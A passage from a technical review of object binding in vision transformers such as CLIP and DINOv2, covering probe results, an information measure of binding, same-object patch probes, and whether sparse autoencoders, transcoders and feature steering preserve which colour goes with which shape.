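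*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a similar result for drawings of two smiley faces with independently chosen attributes. A randomly initialised encoder matched the pretrained one on each face's position, size and skin colour. It failed on eye colour and on the shape of the eyes and mouth, which the pretrained encoder recovered only partially. Large areas of plain colour thus seem easy, and many binding tests use coloured shapes or animals. Crowding makes the task harder for random weights, since the untrained CLIP couldn't find the red sphere among the green spheres and red cubes.

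### A rule or a lookup table

CLIP could produce object vectors through a general rule that combines any colour with any shape, or it could have learned each combination separately. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training a small network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the objects' attributes. They trained it on scenes made from some of the objects and tested it on scenes made only from the others. If CLIP combines red with cube the same way it combines red with sphere and blue with cube, the small network should be able to predict the vectors of scenes containing red cubes even if none appeared in its training data.

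The predictor learned essentially nothing about unseen pairs, and two other kinds of predictor did no better. For CLIP's image vectors, probes identified the right attributes from the predicted vectors in 97% of cases but the right objects in only 17%. For DINOv2, the figures were 100% and 10%. Chance accuracy for objects is about 17%, because two colours and two shapes allow four combinations, and picking two of the four at random succeeds one time in six. These results fit the repaired CLIP's failure on coloured shapes it had not seen in training.

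Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP confuses captions. If the image encoder and the text encoder each learn combinations case by case, nothing ensures that their representations of a new combination match. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that three kinds of predictor found no rule, and they might have missed a complicated one.

The same kind of architecture can learn a rule that applies to new objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch, one for scenes and one for descriptions, and tested them on scenes containing only objects that were absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half of them to identify new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

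These models had advantages that CLIP lacked. Their scenes were sequences of symbols with markers at the start and end of each object, so the input already showed which attributes belonged together. A further experiment removed this help by using images of coloured squares with coloured borders, some noisy and overlapping, and gave similar results. But training in both experiments included descriptions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, which directly rewards binding. The experiments show that a single summary vector can support binding for new combinations, but they don't show whether CLIP would learn to bind attributes from more varied captions alone.

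Uselis and colleagues also fitted formulas to the scene vectors of the models that succeeded. A sum of attribute vectors predicted the attributes of new objects but not which attributes belonged together. A formula with an added term that multiplies attribute vectors, much as the multiplicative codes do, predicted both. Across about 500 trained models, those that identified new objects better also fitted this formula better. For CLIP and DINOv2, the formula recovered attributes but almost no objects.

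### Measuring binding in bits

A probe's accuracy mixes two achievements, since it can improve because the activations reveal the attributes more clearly or because they reveal the pairing. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Let O be the list of objects in a scene, F the list of attributes and Z the model's activations. Binding information is

I(O; Z | F),

the information that Z provides about the objects to someone who already has the attribute list.

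The derivation of a usable formula takes two steps. The information that Z carries about objects and attributes together splits into a part about the attributes and a part about the objects once the attributes are known:

I(O, F; Z) = I(F; Z) + I(O; Z | F).

But the list of objects already determines the list of attributes, so including F on the left adds nothing, and the left side equals I(O; Z). Therefore

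I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

Probes can estimate both terms on the right, because a probe's average loss approximates the uncertainty that remains after reading Z. For scenes with 18 coloured shapes, the initial uncertainty is 39.9 bits about the objects and 7.0 about the attributes, so the binding information can be at most 32.9 bits. A quadratic probe on DINOv2's class token had a loss of 22.0 bits for the objects and 1.6 for the attributes. Subtracting these losses from the initial uncertainty gives 17.9 bits of information about the objects and 5.4 about the attributes. The binding information is the difference, 12.5 bits, or 37.9% of the maximum.

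| Probe and activations | About objects | Binding information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, class token | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, class token | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network, class token | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, patch tokens | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The deep probe has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one but finds little more binding information in the class token. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of this information has a quadratic form, assuming that the deep probe finds nearly all of it.

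The linear probe's figure of 0.8% is partly a result of subtracting the *quadratic* attribute probe's result from that of each object probe on the class token. A linear attribute probe finds only 2.6 bits, and subtracting that instead would give the linear method 3.1 bits, or about 9%. A linear probe still finds far less than a quadratic one, but "almost nothing" overstates the difference.

A probe gives only a minimum for each of the two terms, so subtracting one from the other does not give a minimum for the difference. The safest estimate subtracts all 7.0 bits of attribute information, including any the probe did not find. By that estimate, the class token contains at least 38% of the possible binding information and the patch tokens at least 91%, apart from sampling error.

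The linear result here may be poorer than the 96% that linear probes achieved when reading colours from CLIP because the scenes are more crowded. The earlier scenes had two objects, and when both the colours and the shapes differ, one bit is enough to specify which colour goes with which shape. Here a scene has 18 objects, many of which share a colour or a shape. Koishigarina and colleagues also found that accuracy for CLIP's image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

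Another result appears to conflict with the finding that DINOv2 has no general rule for combining attributes. Huang and colleagues made their quadratic probe reuse weights, so the detector for red squares shared its "red" part with the detector for red circles and its "square" part with the detector for blue squares. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits, which suggests the class token stores different combinations in a fairly regular way. But all 64 coloured shapes occurred in the training scenes. Training the shared probe on some of the coloured shapes and testing it on the rest would show whether the regularity extends to new pairs.

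For the patch tokens, Huang and colleagues used a probe that learns how much weight to give each patch, averages the tokens using those weights, and applies a quadratic readout. When the object was present, the largest weight almost always fell on one of its patches. The probe scored 94.1%. The objects in these images don't overlap, so a red square's colour and shape occur in the same few patches, which makes the high score less surprising. The pixels already contain all the binding information, because processing can't add information about the objects that the image lacks. The score means that DINOv2 keeps nearly all of this information in a form the probe can read. An untrained network would be a useful comparison here too.

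Huang and colleagues found more of the binding information in CLIP (47.7%) than in DINOv2 (41.8%) for scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, using the class token together with an average of the patch tokens. A version of CLIP with higher-resolution input reached 56.4%. This supports the view that CLIP's trouble with captions doesn't come from an unusually poor image encoder.

### Which patches belong to the same object

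Binding also includes representing which patches go together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that takes the tokens x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

P(same) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and W is a symmetric matrix, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. Li and colleagues trained the probe on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. A linear probe is unsuited to this task because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores, whereas sameness depends on how the two patches compare.

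| Model | Best accuracy over all layers |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Large) | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT (Large) | 84.2% |
| CLIP (Large) | 82.9% |
| MAE (Large) | 76.3% |

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. Answering "same" whenever two tokens are close enough in activation space gives 77.2%. The DINOv2 probe does better, so it detects more than general similarity. MAE's poor result shows that the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce a signal this probe can detect. MAE may still contain the information, since simple probes also underestimated it on ImageNet.

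Li and colleagues then restricted W to its diagonal, so the probe could compare the two tokens only channel by channel. For example, it could multiply channel 12 of one token by channel 12 of the other, but not by channel 40. Accuracy fell, so part of the information about which patches belong together is in combinations of channels and would be missed by examining the channels one at a time.

A probe that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes also did worse than the full probe, so the full probe must use something that distinguishes objects of the same class. Li and colleagues examined this with an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe mostly separated the individual objects in DINOv2's middle layers, but increasingly treated all the red cars as one object in later layers.

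Position probably explains much of the separation. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical pixels and the network adds the same position vector to both, self-attention gives them identical outputs. The network can therefore distinguish two identical cars only by position. A probe for each patch's coordinates also became less accurate in the late layers, where the cars merge. Using position is legitimate, since people also distinguish identical objects by location. But the probe that separates the cars may be detecting patches that are near each other and look alike, with no representation of the object's extent.

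*I Walk the Line* (2026) tested whether the model follows an object's outline from patch to patch, as an alternative to relying on nearness or likeness. The objects in its images had the same shape, colour and texture, so likeness was of little help. As a control, each patch was randomly rotated, which broke the outlines but left the patch's content and position unchanged. Same-object probes generally did better on the intact images, so part of the signal depends on continuous contours.

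### The range of patch binding

A probe with 90.2% accuracy could still fail systematically. About 27% of the pairs in the ADE20K test belong to the same object, so a probe that made no other mistakes could miss more than a third of those pairs and still reach 90%. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) examines which pairs a probe of this kind misses.

One answer is pairs that are far apart. In DINOv3, the average probability for two patches of the same object was 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart. For objects covering more than 64 patches, it fell to 0.60 at six to ten patches and 0.50 beyond 22. The curves were similar for objects of different sizes, so distance matters more than size. Singal fitted them with

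P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it settles. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, and c was a little over 0.4 for both. With λ at 5.5, the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches.

The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, though its size varied. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so the presence of the decline is more reliable than any particular value of λ. Singal also accepts that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar tokens.

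Singal also reports that the signal levels off above zero, at 0.43, and interprets this as a part of binding that doesn't depend on distance. But that level would show that the probe still binds distant parts of an object only if patches from *different* objects, the same distance apart, scored clearly lower.

The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. A model could therefore have a strong signal that the patches of a cup belong together, but a weak one for the two ends of a sofa.

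The other systematic failure involves objects of the same class. The probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to classify two patches from different objects as "different" if both objects belonged to the same class, such as two chairs. Matching the pairs for distance or for object size left the gap almost unchanged. A threshold on token similarity produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so general resemblance explains less than half of it. The same confusion appeared on COCO, and it is consistent with the merging of the red cars in DINOv2's later layers. The probe apparently relies partly on whether two patches show the same kind of object, which works well when a photograph contains only one object of that kind.

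### Two results on occlusion

Singal found no difference in binding between fully visible objects and those partly hidden by another object, once they were matched for size. Before matching, the occluded objects in ADE20K scored 8 to 10 points higher, but they also tended to be larger and more central. After matching, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in CLEVR scenes so that objects hid more of each other, the share of binding information in DINOv2 fell steadily from 58.7% to 45.0%.

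These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of binding. Singal's probe receives two patches that each show a visible part of some object. If a vase hides the middle of a book, the probe only has to decide whether two patches of visible cover belong together. Huang and colleagues ask which colour goes with which shape across the whole scene, and they read the answer from one vector that combines the class token with an average of the patch tokens. If a red cube almost covers a grey one, the image shows little of the grey cube's shape, and the outlines of the two run together. Some of the evidence for the pairing is then missing, and the averaging mixes what is left with information from the rest of the scene.

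The comparisons also control for different things. Lowering the camera changes every object's angle and apparent position as well as the overlap, so occlusion may not account for the whole 13.7-point fall. Matching for size may instead understate the effect of occlusion. Hiding part of an object reduces its visible area, so Singal's procedure may compare a half-hidden sofa with a fully visible chair. That comparison would leave out any harm occlusion does by reducing the number of visible patches.

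### Does the model use the signal?

Li and colleagues tested this by disturbing the signal. Their probe's matrix picks out a set of directions in activation space, and they treated each token's component along those directions as its binding part. In layer 18 of DINOv2, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image and left the rest of each token unchanged. They then retrained simple classifiers on the output to label the image's regions by class or to separate its individual objects, and scored the results by overlap with the correct regions.

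| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions by class | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Separating individual objects | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Performance fell most on separating individual objects, as one would expect if the directions carry information about which patches belong together. The rise in the training loss suggests that later layers use something along these directions for the task DINOv2 was trained on, because that loss doesn't depend on human labels or a new classifier.

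Shuffling may do damage by destroying information other than binding, since the same directions could also carry position or class. Shuffling the same number of unrelated directions would show how much damage any disturbance of this size does. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

They also tried to improve the signal by replacing each patch's binding part with the average over the object it belongs to, using the human outlines. The score for separating objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%, while the score for labelling regions by class rose slightly at half strength and fell slightly at full strength. The replacement gives the classifier part of the correct answer, so an improvement shows that the classifier can read these directions, but not that DINOv2 relies on them.

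Attention determines which patches exchange information, so it offers a more direct way to look for evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. On test images of red cars and boats, Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.16 to 0.20) between the probe's score for two patches in a middle layer and the attention between those patches in the next layer. They consider this reasonable, since attention has many other functions.

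*Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines attention without training a probe. It compares two patches of one object with two patches from different objects of the same category in the same image, keeping the distance and direction between the patches the same. Patches of a single object, such as one of two zebras, tend to direct their attention to a common destination. Identical copies of an object have different destinations, and each destination moves with its object. The pairs match in category and distance, so neither correlate that Singal identified can explain the difference.

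## Whether decomposition keeps the object-level information

DINOv2's patch tokens contain nearly all the information about which colour goes with which shape in simple scenes, and its class token contains a fair part of it. But researchers who explain the model with a dictionary work with *codes*, the short lists of coefficients that a sparse autoencoder computes from those tokens. The codes could lose the information about which colour goes with which shape.

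### Three ways to keep information

A decomposition can "keep" what is in a model's activations in three senses:

- *Reconstruction*: the vector x̂ rebuilt from the code is close to the original vector x. The usual measure is the share of variance explained.
- *Decodability*: a probe can still read a given fact from the code z, such as the colour of the square.
- *Behaviour*: the model gives the same outputs when x̂ takes the place of x.

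A decomposition can reconstruct a vector accurately and still lose information that a probe could decode from the original. Suppose image A shows a red square and a blue circle, and image B shows the same shapes with the colours swapped. Both summary vectors contain red, blue, square and circle with a coefficient of 2 each, but a weak "red square" feature has a coefficient of 0.3 in image A and 0 in image B. The vectors are therefore (2, 2, 2, 2, 0.3) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0). A dictionary with exactly these five entries and a limit of four active ones always keeps the four attributes, because their coefficients are larger, so both images get the code (2, 2, 2, 2, 0). The reconstruction of image A retains 16/16.09, or 99.4%, of the vector's squared length, but a probe that could always tell the images apart from the original vectors can do no better than chance on the reconstructions.

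Leaving out an attribute would add 4 to the squared error, while leaving out the pairing adds only 0.09. A dictionary with an entry for each whole object would need only two active entries per image and would lose nothing. Whether the pairing survives depends on which entries are learned in training, and the reconstruction score barely changes either way.

A dictionary can score high on explained variance while describing very little. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on diffusion transformers, which generate images from random noise. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance, although only 1.5% of its entries were ever active over 256,000 tokens. This can happen when a few large components make up nearly all the variance, and the score then reveals almost nothing about the small components.

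Decodability has a fixed upper limit. The encoder computes z from x, and the decoder computes x̂ from z, so neither step can add information about the objects O in the scene:

I(O; x̂) ≤ I(O; z) ≤ I(O; x).

A linear probe may still do better on z than on x, because the encoder's nonlinear steps can turn a combination of channels into a single entry. That would make the fact easier to read without adding any information.

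Unchanged behaviour doesn't guarantee decodability either. A classifier can name the main object in a photograph without using information about which of two objects is red, so its answers could stay the same after the codes lose that information. Conversely, a fact can remain decodable while the behaviour changes, because a probe trained on the codes can adapt to their distortions, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't.

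### From a code per patch to a code per image

If a researcher encodes each patch token separately and keeps the codes in a grid, "red" and "square" are active at the same positions in image A and at different positions in image B. Many analyses then reduce the grid to one list per image. Max-pooling, for example, takes the highest value of each entry over all patches, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1) for both images.

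Averaging loses slightly less information than max-pooling. If the square covers 40% of the patches and the circle 10%, the averages for red, blue, square and circle are (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) in image A and (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) in image B. Red and square have the same average in image A, so we can infer that the square is red. Max-pooling hides this because an entry active on one patch counts as much as an entry active on fifty. The cue is accidental, though, and disappears when the two shapes are the same size.

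A grid of codes keeps place, but it doesn't state which patches belong together. It may still contain the evidence. The probe that Li and colleagues used for this multiplies two patch tokens x and y through a matrix, xᵀWy. Replacing each token with its reconstruction, and leaving aside the constant that the decoder adds, gives

z_xᵀ(W_dᵀWW_d)z_y,

where W_d contains the dictionary's directions. A probe on the codes could therefore make the same comparison by weighting pairs of entries, one from each patch. This works only if the dictionary reconstructs the directions that W relies on, which may account for little of the variance.

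### Linking the patches to the whole

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, tried to keep the two levels connected. On CLIP, they trained a local dictionary of 8,192 entries on the patch tokens and a global dictionary of 2,048 entries on the image vector. A matrix C then predicts the global code from the local ones:

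z_global ≈ ReLU(C z̄_local + b),

where z̄_local is the average of the local codes over all patches. The entries of C can't be negative, and about 99.5% of them are zero, so each global entry depends on roughly 40 local ones.

The researchers first train each dictionary separately. They then freeze both and fit C so that the predicted global code matches the real one and also rebuilds the image vector. Finally, they adjust the local dictionary and C in turn, each to suit the other. The finished matrix reproduces about 80% of the variance in the global codes.

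They tested the links on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with outlines of 40 parts across 11 broad categories. For each category they found the global entry most correlated with it, and for each part the local entry that best matched its outlines. They then checked whether C connected the right parts to the right categories.

| Method | F1 on CLIP | F1 on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned matrix | 0.89 | 0.74 |
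| How often the entries are active together | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two entries are active together with how often this would happen by chance. Both statistical baselines used the same dictionaries and as many links as C, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In a further test on CLIP, with max-pooling instead of averaging, the matrix recovered only 9 of the 40 correct links and F1 fell to 0.36. A softmax-weighted average, which favours the most active patches, gave an F1 of 0.69.

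The global codes also kept much of the information about object classes. A linear classifier using them labeled 78.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.2% for one using CLIP's own vector.

However, the links connect kinds of part with kinds of object across a collection of images, and they don't record which parts belong to the same object in a single image. A link from "wing" to "bird" means that wings tend to accompany birds, whether the picture contains one bird or two. Suppose a brown-winged bird with a red head sits beside a grey-winged bird of the same size with a black head. Swapping the heads leaves the average of the local codes unchanged, provided each part's code stays the same, so C predicts the same global code for both pictures. The real global code might differ, because CLIP's image vector can contain the pairing, but C would not explain the difference.

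### Guiding a dictionary with object outlines

Chang and Krutsylo used labelled outlines to gather what a model represents about an object into one place. Their *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) builds on block-sparse featurizers, whose entries are small groups of directions. They trained it on DINOv3's patch tokens, using outlines of 75 kinds of object from COCO. Each kind starts with its own block, whose directions are those along which patches of that kind have the most energy. After a period of ordinary training, the method adds two terms to the reconstruction loss. One rewards a block for being active on patches of its category and inactive on others. The other starts from a contrast,

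δx = (average token on the object) − (average token on patches without that category),

and penalises ‖δx − δr‖²/‖δx‖², where δr is the same contrast calculated from one block's contribution alone. The penalty is zero if that block reproduces everything that distinguishes the object from the comparison patches. The finished dictionary needs no outlines to encode a new image.

The study primarily measures how coherent a block's strongest responses are across images and how well a few blocks can detect a category. Capture, a supporting measure, is the share of the contrast δx that a single block reconstructs. Patch precision measures how well the block's activity ranks the object's patches above the others. All versions in the table have 4,096 blocks of 12 directions each.

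| Version | Capture | Patch precision | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| Guided starting directions only | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Guidance with fixed loss weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Full method | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Capture doubled while reconstruction got slightly worse, so choosing between these dictionaries by variance explained would favour the one that scatters objects most. The doubling is unsurprising, because the training penalty targets almost exactly what Capture measures. On PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, the method's Capture was 21 points higher than that of SLiCS and 43 points higher than that of Concept-SAE, two earlier methods that use concept labels.

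A better test withheld about half of the categories from the guidance. Chang and Krutsylo trained dictionaries of 75 blocks and, for each withheld category, chose the block that detected it best on separate images. That block detected 66.1% of the pictures containing the category, with false alarms on about 5% of the others. The detection rate was 57.2% for dictionaries without guidance and 59.2% for those with the two extra loss terms but ordinary starting directions and fixed weights. Guidance therefore has a modest effect beyond the labels it used.

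These blocks are organised around categories. The contrast leaves out patches from other objects of the same category, so the training does not require the "dog" block to distinguish two dogs. Its coefficients could still differ between a brown dog and a white one, which would keep colour and kind together in each dog's patches. But Capture is 43%, so more than half of what distinguishes an object from its surroundings is missing from its block, and the object's colour may be part of what is missing.

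### Putting the codes back into the model

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested behaviour directly. They replaced the small network inside each layer of CLIP's image encoder and left the attention steps alone. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds a network's output from the network's input. The cross-layer kind rebuilds the output of layer j from the sparse codes of that layer and all earlier ones:

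ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ.

In the version reported below, each token has at most 128 active features per layer. The transcoders explained roughly 90% of the variance in the outputs. The table gives CLIP's accuracy at classifying images after the replacement.

| What the transcoders replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Class token, all 12 layers | 61.7% | 43.4% | 80.9% |
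| All tokens, last 5 layers | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |

Replacing the computation for the class token does no harm, but this is a mild test because the class token still collects information from intact patch tokens. Replacing it for the patch tokens alone, in every layer, lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 to the same 51.1%, so the damage comes from the patches. Errors also build up through the layers because each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but now receives activations altered by earlier transcoders.

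Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of lost accuracy. On COCO, one type of transcoder explained 89.3% of the variance in a CLIP model with large patches and 89.5% in a model with small patches. Replacing all tokens in all layers with reconstructions lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first model and 9.4 in the second.

All of these tests score CLIP on naming classes, so a stable score wouldn't show that the pairing of colours and shapes had survived. Testing the altered model on captions with swapped colours would hardly help. The original CLIP is already close to guessing on them, so the choices could stay almost the same even if the replacement destroyed the pairing completely. A behavioural test can reveal the loss only if the model's performance on it depends on the pairing.

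*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looks for small sets of dictionary features that account for a prediction. Starting from the output, it selects the features in the last layer that matter most for the class, then the features in the layer before that matter most for those, and so on back to the beginning. It measures the resulting circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

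where m is the score for the class relative to the average class, G is the full set of features, and ∅ is the empty set. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% for a supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits made from single channels reached 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, so the dictionaries clearly give a more compact account of these predictions.

However, the figures don't measure how much the dictionaries lose. The full set G includes an error term for each layer, which contains whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and a circuit may include these terms. One of the published circuits, for a feature that responds to the left side of an object, includes them.

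To keep the circuits readable, the method also averages each feature over all tokens, which discards where in the image the feature was active. In its account of how a ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear in the early layers, features for round shapes join them by layer 6, and a feature for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. This sequence is plausible, but a red apple among green leaves would also activate "green" and "round", and the averages may not distinguish that picture from one of a green apple. The ViT can combine the two attributes where they occur together, but the simplified circuit no longer shows that it does.

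### Edits to one object or to the whole image

Steering with dictionary features is another way to test the decomposition. An edit that changes one object but not its neighbour would be good evidence that the decomposition represents them separately. Such an edit is difficult with a summary vector. Adding more "red" to the list (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 1, 1) for both drawings, which doesn't determine which object should become redder. Uselis and colleagues could edit a single object in CLIP's image vector only because they had estimated a direction for each whole object.

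Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP's summary vector without labels, and their edit applies to the whole image. They multiply all the active coefficients by a factor γ, decode the result, and add λ times the change to the original vector. If x̂ is the reconstruction and b the decoder's constant, the edited vector is

x + α(x̂ − b), with α = λ(γ − 1).

They then restore the vector's original length. The edit raised zero-shot accuracy on three image collections by 0.9 to 4.1 points. But if the dictionary were perfect, x̂ would equal x and the edit would be x + α(x − b). Since b starts as the average activation, this moves the image away from the average image, which doesn't require a dictionary. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the individual features are the right ones.

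Amplifying selected features raised accuracy much more, from 64.0% to 85.4% on CIFAR-100, when the true labels of similar images guided the selection. A baseline called CLIP Steering reached 84.1% with such labels, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most useful for reconstructing a vector need not be the most useful for the task. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction lowered one CLIP model's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 17 to 26 points, depending on the version, which supports this conclusion.

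Benou and Riklin Raviv suppressed the local entry for a part, such as a snake's body, in the codes of patches inside that part's outline. The probability of the predicted class fell by up to 16.7 points on average. Suppressing the entry outside the outline had much less effect, and suppressing random entries had almost none. The edit reaches the prediction only through the average over patches, the matrix C and a newly trained classifier, not through CLIP's own layers, so the result doesn't show control over a single object. If the entry is equally active on two snakes in a picture, removing it from one gives the same average as halving it in both. The edit also has more effect inside the outline partly because the entry is active there, so suppressing it removes more from the average.

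Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turned edited activations back into pictures. They change a patch token h by

h′ = h + (γ − 1)z_k d_k,

where z_k is the coefficient of the chosen entry and d_k its direction. Only the change passes through the dictionary, so its reconstruction error stays out of the result. They apply the edit to the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the entry's total activation, run the rest of the encoder, and generate an image with a separate decoder. In one example, strengthening an entry turned a bird's pale tail feathers bright white. The top images had left open whether the entry was about the tail's colour, its pose or the bird being in flight.

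The same study steered entries in a dictionary for the class token by editing the patches that influence them, and compared two ways of building the edit. Adding the gradient (the direction that raises the entry fastest) soon changed the lighting and appearance of the whole picture, and the image collapsed at low strength. Using the directions of the patch entries that contributed most changed the image gradually around the relevant regions; for example, a bird's neck turned from brown to grey with black spots. So the decomposition helps keep an edit local. But the method selects patches by activation or influence, not by object, so if two birds have the same pale tail, the edit will probably change both.

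Editing the entries also gave imprecise control. When Gu and colleagues encoded the edited pictures again, the chosen patch entry had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. For class-token entries the figure was 87.0%. The decoder that produces the pictures was trained on whole images and may add things that usually accompany the change, so the pictures aren't a direct view of the entry.

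*D-Scope* comes closest to editing one object. If a user asks for a red dress, the method uses SigLIP 2 to find the dictionary entry whose most activating patches best match the text. It then adds that entry's direction to the image generator's tokens inside an outline of the dress, at every step of generation. Matching the difference between "red dress" and "dress" worked better than matching "red dress", because the difference favours entries for the colour over entries for dresses. With the best dictionaries, adding one entry's direction achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from a direction calculated with access to the desired image.

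The object's outline comes from SAM 3, a separate segmentation model, so the experiment doesn't show that the dictionary distinguishes the dress from other things. The region outside the outline also changed, about as much as it did with the direction calculated from the desired image, but less than it did when the generator started again from a new prompt. Raising the strength of one entry from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the outline without improving the dress. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each case and measured success with SigLIP 2, the same model that selected the entry.

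### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

Xu and colleagues suggest that better matching didn't reliably keep edits local because they choose an entry by what activates it, while the effect of an edit depends on what its direction adds to the model. This is the distinction that Doumanoglou and colleagues draw between reading and writing directions, and ignoring it has side effects even in a perfectly linear model. Suppose r is how red a surface is and n is how bright the light is, and a layer has two channels:

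channel 1 = r + n, channel 2 = n.

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 predicts r without error, so the best direction for predicting r is (1, −1). But when the surface becomes redder by 1, the activations move along (1, 0). If we steer along the predicting direction by adding (½, −½), the difference between the channels rises by 1 as intended, but channel 2 falls by ½. Later layers that read brightness from channel 2 then receive activations that match a redder surface in dimmer light. Steering along (1, 0) makes exactly the intended change, but that direction predicts r poorly because channel 1 also rises when the light gets brighter.

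A probe is trained to predict, so its weights include corrections for other signals that interfere with the prediction. Adding those weights to the activations changes those signals too. A dictionary entry's encoder weights have the same problem. Its decoder direction is a better candidate for steering because training fits it to the activations, but it can still include whatever usually occurs alongside the content it represents.

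The gap between predicting an object and controlling it is wider when a feature tracks a correlate, something that often appears with the object. A grass feature predicts cows well in ordinary photographs, but strengthening it would at best add grass. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* repaired a ViT by removing one such feature for each of seven classes. For example, photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the ViT's evidence for "freight car" included a graffiti feature. After the removals, the average score for telling images of the class from images that contained only the correlate rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (0.5 is guessing), and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The edit worked because the goal was to remove the correlate.

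A feature can also be active where the network finds its evidence but have little effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined eight hand-picked dictionary entries for parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, in a convolutional network that identifies aircraft. The dictionary explained 99.78% of the variance. Blurring the area around an entry's most active position lowered the score for the correct class by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases, while blurring a random area lowered the score by 1.1 and changed the prediction in 4.5% of cases. Setting the entry to zero at its most active position lowered the score by only 0.007. Setting it to zero at all 49 positions lowered the score by 0.098 and never changed the prediction.

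Part of the difference arises because the network averages its 49 positions before classifying, which reduces an edit at one position to a forty-ninth of its local size. Blurring also removes many features at once, including others that respond to the same landing gear. The entries located evidence well, but each contained only a small part of it. Eight entries in one network are too few to show how common this is.

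Pairings present a further difficulty because the change needed to swap colours depends on the scene. In the multiplicative code, with rows for red and blue and columns for square and circle, image A is (1, 0; 0, 1) and image B is (0, 1; 1, 0). Adding (−1, 1; 1, −1) to image A swaps its colours and gives image B. Adding the same matrix to image B gives (−1, 2; 2, −1), which describes no scene. A quadratic probe could read the pairing from this code perfectly, but no fixed direction swaps the colours in both images.

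### How to measure binding before and after

None of these experiments measures how much binding information a model's activations contain before a sparse decomposition and how much remains afterwards. The measure that Huang and colleagues introduced would make this possible. With F as the list of attributes in a scene, the share of binding information that a dictionary keeps is

I(O; x̂ | F) / I(O; x | F).

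Their scenes of 18 coloured shapes are a good starting point, because DINOv2's patch tokens have nearly all of this information to lose. The test would run as follows:

1. Train dictionaries on DINOv2's patch tokens and class tokens, with several sizes, limits on active entries and random seeds. Train some on photographs and some on the coloured shapes, since a dictionary could fail on the shapes merely because they are unfamiliar.
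2. Train the same kind of probe on x and on x̂. These have equal numbers of channels, so neither probe has more adjustable weights. A full quadratic probe on a code with 32,000 entries would have about 500 million.
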